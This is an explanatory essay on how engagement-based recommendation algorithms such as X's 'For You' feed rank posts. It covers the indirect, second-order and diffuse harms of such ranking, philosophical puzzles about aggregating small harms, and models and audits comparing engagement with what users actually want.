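# Indirect and second-order harms of recommendation algorithms: compulsive use, misinformation and the limits of technical fixes

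## How a recommender system decides what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user separately. On the large social media and video platforms, the items it selects fill most of the screen. When a person opens the app, the software has already picked a few dozen items out of millions. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles on such systems in social media, online shopping, navigation and generative AI, covering outcomes from radicalisation to traffic congestion.

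Some of the harm that people attribute to recommenders comes from single bad items, such as fraudulent advertisements, which a platform can in principle find and remove. Other suspected harms, such as compulsive use, the spread of false claims and hostility between political camps, could arise even when every item in a feed is lawful. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the software selects items.

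### The pipeline

The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter, which in August 2026 published the working code of its "For You" feed, the default view in the app. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, follows a single request through the system. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It represents the user and each post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The user's list reflects both recent activity and a longer-lasting profile, so watching videos of house fires one evening can change the candidates the next morning. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

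Next, a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) estimates about sixty quantities for each remaining post. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, send it to a friend, follow its author, mute the author, or report the post. A few are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will look at it. None of the sixty measures quality or truth. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the products to get the post's score.

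The order of the feed mostly follows the scores, with some corrections. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with later posts reduced further to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about fifteenth place, which lets the system collect data on how people respond to it. Another step spaces out similar posts. Fifty posts remain after these steps, up to fifteen may be removed in a last round of safety checks, and the user gets thirty-five, with advertisements placed between them.

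The platform then logs which posts the user replied to, which ones they scrolled past, and how long each stayed on the screen. These records become training data. If the model had put the chance of a reply at 3% and the user did reply, training shifts the model's parameters so that similar posts get a higher estimate next time. Behaviour prompted by one feed therefore helps to shape the next. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X counts a block or a report in ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed, so a group that passes a link around a chat and reports the post together should have much less influence.

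Other platforms work in broadly the same way, though the details differ. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much engagement each is likely to get from the user.

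### The scoring formula

Write $u$ for a user, $i$ for an item and $a$ for an action the user might take. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

Here $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the model's estimate, learned from data, of the probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on seeing item $i$. People at the platform choose $w_a$, the weight given to that action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an angry post, the chances are 4% and 3%.

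- Calm post: 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.15
- Angry post: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34

The angry post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as to like the calm one. The formula has no term for anger, but anger draws replies, and replies carry a high weight. If the weight of a reply were below 2.4, the calm post would rank first, even though the predictions would be the same. Better prediction cannot settle which order is right, because only the weights differ between them.

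The sum also scores each post separately. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that candidate posts in X's code cannot influence one another's predictions. This keeps the scores stable, and X can reuse them for three minutes if the user refreshes. The corrections for repeated authors and for similarity do compare posts, but only within a single feed. The formula has no term for the effect a thousand posts of one kind might have on a person over a year.

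### The weights X has published

Twitter first published its formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described as a first for a major social media platform. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the weights, which are no longer current, as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, making a reply worth 27 likes. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports an interpretation in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes, and a reply that the author then answered was worth 75 retweets. The two accounts differ by a factor of two on how many likes a plain reply was worth, but in both a reply counted far more than a like.

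In January 2026 X released the design of a rebuilt system but left out the weights, which heise complained about in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X published the weights on 13 August 2026 and has kept changing them. Mick reports the latest values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026.

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | Early December 2026 (Mick) |
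|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | not given |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In the August version, a reply counted ten times as much as a like, as in the invented example, so the calm post would have scored 0.075 and the angry one 0.17. X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between two people who follow each other, which would widen the gap further.

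The negative weights can reverse this result. At the August values, the angry post would lose its lead if the user were just 0.22 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on it than on the calm one. X's formula therefore doesn't reward every kind of reaction, and it penalises posts that visibly annoy people. But the user has to press the button. If they reply to an infuriating post instead of dismissing it, the formula counts the reply in the post's favour.

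The weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already collected. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Reports therefore need a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. For example, if a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.004% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.009.

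Any published formula also goes out of date quickly. Mick recorded four changes to X's weight on "not interested" between August and early December. X has also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, and says such posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force because a switch that controls it is missing from the public code. More generally, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in 2023, a weight does not show how many more people will see a post, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them. Only the company could measure that, by running a test.

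### Advertising and A/B tests

Most large platforms charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. Advertisements appear throughout the feed, so a user who scrolls for longer sees more of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform has 100 million daily users, shows each of them thirty advertisements a day and earns half a cent per showing. It takes in $15 million a day. If a new set of weights lengthens the average visit by 1% and the number of advertisements shown rises in proportion, the platform earns another $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year. Users would not notice a change of that size, but the added revenue would easily cover the salaries of the engineers who found it.

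To find such changes, platforms use A/B tests. The company assigns users at random to version A or version B of the feed and compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feed. If version B does better on the measures the company tracks, everyone gets it, and the next candidate is tested against it. Pappalardo and colleagues describe such internal experiments as routine, with maximum engagement as a goal, and note that outside researchers have little access to the results. Milli and colleagues report one result that did become public. In randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

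Repeated over hundreds of tests, this works rather like selective breeding. Angry posts can do well without anyone at the company intending it, as long as formulas that favour them hold people a little longer and the test measures how long people stay. A two-week test will also miss effects that take a year to build up and anything that nobody recorded, such as a lost hour of sleep or a quarrel at home.

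A company that tracks whether users return next month, and not only how many minutes they spend today, has some reason to avoid feeds that people regret. X occasionally places a survey in the feed, and its penalties for "not interested" and "mute" would make little sense if only clicks counted. How far engagement differs from what people want is an empirical question. But behavioural data costs little to collect and arrives within seconds, which gives it a lasting advantage over measures that require asking people or waiting.

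### Amplification and its baseline

Critics often accuse platforms of amplifying certain kinds of content. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives an item compared with a stated alternative ranking. The word has no definite meaning without that alternative, because every feed shows some posts and leaves out others, so there is no unranked feed to use as a default baseline.

The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which is convenient because several platforms offer one, and which reflects users' own choices about whom to follow. An algorithmic feed both reorders the posts of followed accounts and adds posts from accounts the user never chose. Suppose that a fifth of the posts in someone's chronological feed are political. In the algorithmic feed, half the posts come from followed accounts, and 30% of those are political; the other half come from strangers, and 10% of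 those are political. An auditor who compares the two feeds will correctly find no amplification of politics, because the overall share is still a fifth. A second auditor, who looks only at posts from followed accounts, will find, also correctly, that the ranking raised the political share by half. If the algorithmic feed also keeps the person scrolling for twice as long, they will see twice as many political posts even though the overall share hasn't changed.

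The chronological feed never shows posts from accounts that the user does not follow, so any appearance of such a post in the recommended feed counts as infinite amplification. The chronological feed is itself biased towards accounts that post often and those that happened to post just before the user logged in.

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with two baselines. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in mixed order. The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side than the chronological ones. This difference alone could not establish that the ranking went against users' preferences. Someone might follow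 a mixed set of accounts and prefer their angrier posts but have no setting to say so, in which case the ranking would match what that user wanted. The researchers therefore built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most, and used it as the second baseline.

### How to read the experiments

Studies of recommenders mostly report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies. In the Twitter audit, tweets in the engagement-based feed were 0.47 SD angrier and 0.24 SD more hostile than those in the chronological feed, where one SD is the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average tweet from the engagement-based feed was angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets and more hostile than about 59%, against 50% if the ranking had made no difference. These figures measure the content of a feed.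 To measure its effects on people, researchers have to assign users at random to different feeds and compare the users some weeks later. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes such an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. Effects on people tend to be much smaller than effects on content, and an effect of 0.1 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A null result means that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero, and its value depends on the margin of error. An estimate of 0.02 SD with a range from −0.02 to 0.06 rules out a large effect, while the same estimate with a range from −0.30 to 0.34 rules out very little. Even a precise null result can miss effects that spread from one group to the other. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that users in the control group still feel the indirect effects of what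 the treated users see and do. If a ranking makes everyone's conversation a little worse, the difference between the two groups can stay close to zero.

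## What makes a harm indirect, second-order or diffuse

A ranking that makes everyone's conversation slightly worse does a different kind of harm from a fraudulent advertisement. The advertisement takes one person's money, and the victim can usually say which advertisement it was. When a conversation deteriorates, no single post is to blame, people may have changed how they write, and nobody can say how much worse off any one participant is. Four definitions separate these features:

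- A direct harm comes from a single recommended item.
- An indirect harm arises through an intermediate step, such as repeated exposure or a change in the user's habits.
- A second-order harm arises because users, content makers or the system itself adapt to the ranking.
- A diffuse harm falls so thinly on so many people that investigators can seldom trace a single case to its cause.

"Direct" and "indirect" describe the route from the recommendation to the harm. Adaptation is one possible step on that route, so every second-order harm is also indirect. "Diffuse" describes how the harm is distributed, so both direct and indirect harms can be diffuse. Suppose one advertisement sells a supplement that gives each buyer an extra one-in-100,000 chance of liver disease. The harm is direct because seeing one item is enough. It is also diffuse because doctors could not tell which patients would have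 fallen ill anyway.

### Four test cases

Product compliance means meeting the legal and safety rules for a product. Inspectors usually check it item by item or defect by defect, such as by testing whether a toaster gives shocks. Much content moderation works the same way. Someone reports a post, and the platform compares it with a standard. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank report from 2026, points out that this approach makes sense if an identifiable object causes the harm and removing the object stops it. Only one of the four cases below clearly fits that description.

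| Case | Indirect | Second-order | Diffuse | Would an item-by-item check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommended scam | No | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the fraud |
| A lawful dieting video, shown hundreds of times to a susceptible teenager | Yes | Yes, if the feed narrowed in response to the teenager | No | No |
| A newspaper that writes angrier headlines because they rank better | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
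| A non-user who catches a disease from a neighbour persuaded against vaccination | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if the content broke a rule |

The scam advertisement contains everything a reviewer needs to identify it: a false promise, perhaps a faked endorsement, and a link to a payment page. Reviewers will miss some scams because fraudsters disguise them, but better inspection would catch more. Removing the advertisement also prevents any later effects, such as a victim's loss of trust in genuine appeals from charities.

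A reviewer could be right to approve a dieting video, and the video could still harm someone, because the harm depends on how often it appears and who is watching. Banning it would also be a mistake, since another viewer might find it useful. *Regulating Recommending*, an article on the law of recommender systems, holds more generally that dissemination can turn fairly innocuous content into a problem. The harm from the dieting video is not diffuse, however, because it falls heavily on one person, and an investigator with the viewing records might well be able to trace it.

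The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, dealt with a similar pattern. According to CFG, algorithms had served her more than 2,100 items related to depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months, about eleven or twelve a day, including some she had not looked for. The inquest attributed her death to self-harm and found that what she saw online was affecting her badly at the time. A Meta executive told the inquest that it was safe for people to express themselves in this way. That may be a reason to allow each post, but it does not justify sending one child two thousand of them. Dieting videos are an imperfect parallel because self-harm material comes much closer to breaking most platforms' rules.

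In the newspaper case, every headline may be lawful and accurate. The harm, if there is any, lies in the difference between these headlines and the ones the editors would have written under another ranking, and no reviewer can see that difference. It would also reach people who read the paper in print and never open the feed. The nearest documented parallel is political. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) reports complaints from European political parties that they then had to use far more negative content because engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen. The parties had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, so their complaints are weaker evidence than a measured change in their posts would be.

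Stricter content rules would not necessarily help. Szymielewicz and Głowacka quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, as saying that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what is allowed, wherever the company sets it. If so, a stricter limit would change which posts fall just inside it, but creators would still have a reason to make such posts.

The disease case is an externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. The platform gained viewing time and the neighbour got something to watch, but the person who fell ill had no part in the exchange. A reviewer might remove a false claim about a vaccine but would pass a true account of a rare side effect, even though seeing it repeatedly could still put someone off vaccination. How often this happens would have to be measured. The platform's own tests would also miss the illness, because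 they compare users with other users.

Product rules can limit a harm even when it is diffuse. Car exhaust does a little harm to many people, and no doctor can trace a patient's asthma to a particular car. Inspectors can still limit the harm because they can measure each car's emissions, which add up in a fairly predictable way. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a recipe video or an angry headline, because its contribution to harm depends on what else people see and how they respond. This is one reason the EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", meaning risks to society as a whole.

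### Other ways of classifying harm

Published taxonomies mostly sort harms by what they damage or where researchers measure them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) distinguishes five types. Representational harms reflect unjust beliefs about social groups, and allocative harms concern how systems distribute resources. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities, and social-system harms increase inequity or destabilise society. The taxonomy allows for grey areas and for several harms in one case. The newspaper's headlines could cause both interpersonal and social-system harm, for example, but a regulator couldn't tell from either label whether to examine the headlines or the ranking.

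Pappalardo and colleagues sort outcomes by level. They place radicalisation at the individual level and polarisation at the system level, while the variety of what people consume can be measured for one user, one item or everybody together. A feed can have different effects at different levels. If it leads each person to read more widely but everyone to the same few sources, variety rises for individuals and may fall for society.

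*Regulating Recommending* comes closest to distinguishing direct from indirect harm. It observes that the content itself is often at fault in individual problems such as harassment, while recommending plays a large part in systemic ones such as voter manipulation. The dieting case is an exception because it harms an individual even though the content is not at fault.

### The arithmetic of small effects

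Suppose that a measure of distress follows a bell curve in a population of 100 million, and draw a line that separates off the most distressed 5%. The line lies 1.645 SD above the average. Now suppose that a change in ranking raises everyone's distress by 0.03 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The share of people beyond the line becomes

$$1-\Phi(1.645-0.03)\approx 0.053$$

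where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. The share has risen by about 0.3 percentage points, which is some 300,000 people.

To detect the shift, researchers could assign people at random to the old or the new ranking and compare average distress. The number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.03^2}\approx 17{,}400$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. A trial that counted people beyond the line instead of comparing averages would need about 76,000 people per group.

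These figures assume that everyone shifts by the same amount, that the spread of scores stays the same, that nobody drops out and that the control group is unaffected. If the control group felt half the effect through contact with other users, the measured difference would be 0.015 SD and the trial would need about 70,000 people per group. Researchers would need fewer people if they also measured distress beforehand. With an unaffected control group and a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later scores, about 8,900 per group would be enough. A large platform could find the participants for either trial in an afternoon, but it would have to ask them how they felt because its click logs don't measure distress.

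Nobody in this example has become much more distressed. The 300,000 people who crossed the line were just short of it before, and they moved by the same 0.03 SD as everyone else. Unless something important happens at the line, such as people becoming unable to work, the total shift describes the harm better than the number of crossings.

Suppose instead that the harm falls on a few people, so that 3% of the population shift by a full SD and the rest do not shift at all. The average effect is still 0.03 SD, and a trial on the general population would still need more than 17,000 people per group. But about 630,000 more people now cross the line, twice the earlier increase, and they have become much more distressed. This assumes that the 3% started out with the same spread of distress as everyone else. If they had all been past the line already, the count would not change, though they would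 still suffer more. If researchers could identify the susceptible 3% in advance, a trial with fewer than twenty of them per group would in principle be enough.

CFG argues that small average effects in studies of social media are to be expected, whether or not some users suffer serious harm. A small average can hide serious harm, but it doesn't show that such harm exists, since researchers would also find a small average if social media did very little to anyone. To tell the difference, they need to know how effects vary between people, and CFG fairly complains that platforms hold most of the necessary data.

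### Parfit's harmless torturers

If a shift of 0.03 SD is too small for anyone to notice, it may not wrong anybody. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped acting wrongly.

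One explanation of the wrong is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is as large as it was under the old method. This explanation works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Some people deny that it can, but then none of the thousand turns makes the pain worse, which seems to imply that the victim never suffers. To avoid this, one would have to reject the principle that if each step is no worse than the last, the end is no worse than the beginning. In that case, acts that individually make nothing worse can together cause agony, so the smallness of each effect would still be no excuse.

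The other explanation is that an act that harms no one may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Parfit preferred this explanation in 1984 because it was less controversial. Many people think a lone torturer would do nothing wrong by unnoticeably increasing a pain that had natural causes. If they are right, what each of the thousand torturers adds to the pain cannot explain why they act wrongly, because the lone torturer adds just as much.

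Parfit (1988) reversed his position in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. Suppose that the torture machines are already turned half-way up, either because five hundred torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning caused a short circuit. One more press has the same effect on the victims in both cases, so Parfit held that it must be equally wrong. He also found that appeals to what a group does together depend on adding up individual effects, since the only way to say who belongs to the harmful group may be to ask whose acts have some real effect, however small. He still thought such appeals useful, but only as a psychological aid for people who find it hard to care about tiny fractions.

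Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, raises a related objection using another of Parfit's cases. People near a desert can each pour a pint of water into a cart that supplies a crowd of thirsty men, and each pint gives each man about a drop. If a pint makes no difference, telling people to pour it to do their part is no use, because they cannot see how pouring it is part of helping. If taking part only means showing solidarity, they could hold up a banner and keep the water. Nefsky concludes that a satisfactory answer has to show how the single act can help. A user asked to stop replying to infuriating posts could reasonably ask how their stopping can help.

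One possible answer is that a single act might trigger the harm. Parfit noted in 1984 that a one-in-a-million risk matters if it is a risk to a million people, or if someone runs it a million times. One more vaccine refusal will usually cause no outbreak, but it may cause one. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* disputes this kind of reply. One difficulty is that systems often have slack, so the chance that a single act triggers the harm may be far smaller than an equal share of the blame would suggest. But slack only makes the tipping point hard to find. If a thousand refusals together cause an outbreak, an additional refusal must make a difference at some point.

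These puzzles apply less to a company with a single ranking formula than to its users. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, limits the problem to people who have no shared way of making decisions and do not mean to act together. A company does have a way of making decisions, so it can be held responsible for the whole effect of its formula. Its series of A/B tests, each changing the feed by an amount users cannot notice, resembles the torturers' old method, in which one person turned one victim's switch a thousand times. The problem remains for the thousands of users whose replies train the system, and for newspapers that each make their headlines a little angrier.

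The torturers example also supports only a limited conclusion about feeds. Each victim receives a thousand small effects and ends up in agony, whereas each person in the arithmetical example receives one small effect and ends up 0.03 SD more distressed. Someone can therefore condemn the torturers without accepting that slight annoyance to 100 million people is as bad as the ruin of a few. Parfit did think that large numbers roughly cancel out the smallness of an effect, but that is a further claim. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) takes up a version of this claim in discussing what people may do to stop someone who would inflict a small harm on each of many victims. The case for adding up small effects is strongest where they accumulate on the same people, as with the teenager and the dieting videos.

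### The problem of many hands

Even when the total harm is clearly wrong, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. *Governing online platforms* (Helberger, Pierson and Poell, 2018) describes it as several parties contributing to a problem in such different ways that nobody can easily say who is responsible for what. In the vaccination case, someone posted the story, an engineer set the weights, the company approved them and the neighbour made a choice, so each can blame the others with some justification.

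Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes a later, narrower definition from a book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, in which the problem arises when people can reasonably hold a collective, but no individual, responsible for an outcome. This definition fits a company whose engineers each made a small, defensible change. It fits the newspaper case less well, because the platform, its rivals, the editors and the readers do not form a collective that anyone could hold responsible.

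Helberger and colleagues argue that platforms, users and public institutions should share responsibility. They borrow Thompson's proposal to focus less on who caused a past outcome and more on who is responsible for the organisation's design. For a platform, this includes its sorting algorithms, its reporting tools and the incentives it gives users. Shared responsibility can become an excuse for the strongest party, and Helberger and colleagues acknowledge that platforms and users have unequal power. But Parfit points out that blame is not a fixed quantity, so two murderers do not each deserve half the blame that one would. A user's choice may therefore deserve criticism without reducing the platform's responsibility.

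### Thinly spread benefits

Defenders of recommender systems can reply that if small harms count when they fall on 100 million people, so do small pleasures, useful facts and moments of relief from boredom. Parfit's principles apply to both. His desert case is about benefits, and ignoring its drops of water would be as wrong as ignoring the turns of the switch. The arithmetic is also nearly symmetrical. If a ranking reduced everyone's distress by 0.03 SD, about 300,000 fewer people would be beyond the line, and researchers would need just as large a trial to detect the reduction.

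This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies a tiny harm by the population and stops there. It also shows that the multiplication is risky when the estimate is uncertain. If a trial finds a rise in distress of 0.01 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.03 SD, the result for a population of 100 million is consistent with anything from about 200,000 fewer people beyond the line to about 430,000 more. These numbers are large because the population is large, and the trial result is too uncertain to show whether the ranking helps or hurts.

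Counting benefits by the same rule as harms does not guarantee that the benefits are larger, or that a positive total justifies the feed. Parfit's comparisons hold the final distribution fixed, whereas real feeds change it. A feed might give most users a little amusement and a few teenagers an eating disorder, and many people would object to that exchange even if the total were positive. Consent also matters, because an adult user can weigh the entertainment against the risks and decide to stay, but the person who caught a neighbour's disease was not a user and had no such choice.

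## Engagement as a measure of what people want

An adult who knows a feed's drawbacks and keeps opening it seems to prefer having it. Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would choose after thinking it over, with the relevant facts and without immediate temptation. The three can differ. Someone might scroll until one in the morning, say in a survey that they enjoy the app, and delete it once they add up the hours. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so behaviour and survey answers are only evidence of it, and either can be misleading.

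The case against engagement-based ranking runs roughly as follows:

1. The system shows people the items with the highest predicted engagement.
2. Some engagement is impulsive. People click, reply or keep watching without having decided that the item is worth their time.
3. The system therefore selects items that people would not choose on reflection.
4. Those items leave people worse off.

The description of the system is about right, although X's formula also subtracts points when it predicts that a user will mute an author or press "not interested". Most people would admit that they sometimes click on impulse. To conclude that the system selects items they would reject, we also need to know that the posts they can't resist are often different from the ones they are most glad to have seen. If they are the same posts, maximising engagement also gives people what they value. And even if people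 would reject an item on reflection, it may not be bad for them, since they can be wrong about what is good for them.

### A model of users with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out when maximising engagement fails the user. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume that the guest wanted more. The platform in their model aims only to make users better off but can see only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

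A user in the model views items one after another. Four quantities describe the feed and the user's alternatives:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the user, by their own considered judgement, while they still want more.
- $W$ is the value of what they could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that they still want more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks them, so that they move on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

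A visit has two phases. While the user still wants more, they view $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gain $\bar v - W$ from each. Then they have had enough, but they cannot leave until an item fails to hook them. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs them $W$ and gives them nothing. If $S$ is the total value of the visit to the user and $T$ is the number of items viewed, then

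$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model measures engagement by $T$. Users know from experience roughly what a visit is worth to them, and they don't visit at all if $E[S]$ would be negative. The table applies the formulas to invented feeds, all with $W=1$.

| Feed | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
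| Original | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the company tests the more interesting feed and the moreish feed against the original. In both tests, the average visit lengthens from two items to three, a 50% rise in engagement. The more interesting feed raises the value of a visit from 4 to 6 and the moreish feed cuts it from 4 to 3, but the company cannot tell this from session lengths alone.

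If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until they reach six items, at which point the user gains nothing from them. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user deletes the account. Until then, the company's engagement figures steadily improve. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the feed with the most engagement is worth exactly zero to the user.

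The padded feed is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The user keeps watching because they still need the answer, not on impulse, so the case against engagement doesn't depend entirely on impulsive clicking. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, whenever the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

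Posts that are harder to resist can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that $\bar v = 3 + 2p$, with $q$ still at one half. The value of a visit then peaks at 5 when $p$ is 0.5, compared with 4 when $p$ is zero, so a platform that removed everything irresistible would make this user worse off. But engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.88, when the user views more than nine items and again gains nothing.

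Under some conditions engagement is a good guide. If $p$ never exceeds a small number $\alpha$, and $\bar v$ always stays within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$, then the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*]+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

by getting the most engaging feed instead of the best one, where $T^*$ is the length of a visit to the best feed. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$, $v_0=3$ and visits of two items, the loss is at most about 0.56 out of a possible 4 or so. So engagement works when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally worthwhile. A small library of lectures might meet these conditions, but a platform that picks from millions of posts on every subject probably doesn't.

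This simplified model assumes that items are independent of one another, that users' tastes never change, and that a person's considered judgement is their real preference. Nobody has measured $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$ for an actual feed, so the model cannot show that any platform favours tempting content over content its users would choose on reflection. It does show that a well-intentioned company with perfect records of how long people stay might be unable to tell whether its platform does this. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer psychological assumptions. In its model, each item has some lasting value and some temptation, and people differ in how much weight they give each when choosing.

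There is also evidence that personalised ranking helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that in a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. However, a bestseller list is a weak baseline, and someone choosing a product to buy probably thinks harder than someone scrolling.

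### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In the 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, the 806 participants also said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
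| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those in the engagement-based feed to those in the chronological one. The difference is only about enough to move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, but it contradicts the claim that the ranking showed people things they didn't want. The claim does hold for political tweets, where the engagement-based feed contained angrier and more partisan posts and users wanted them less. An average political tweet from that feed would rank at about the 43rd percentile of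 the chronological ones.

The survey answers suggest that Twitter's engagement-based feed was barely better than the chronological feed overall and worse for politics, but it would look clearly better if judged only by the extra time people spent on Twitter with it. The chronological feed isn't a demanding standard, since it isn't designed to find the best posts.

The audit's second baseline, a feed re-ranked by what users said they valued, is a more demanding comparison. Each of the roughly twenty tweets shown to a user scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and it made readers happier.

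The improvement was uneven, though. The new feed was less hostile because it cut attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different from those after the engagement-based feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore serve individuals better while doing little for relations between political camps. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side, which suggests that some of the problem came from the details of the re-ranking.

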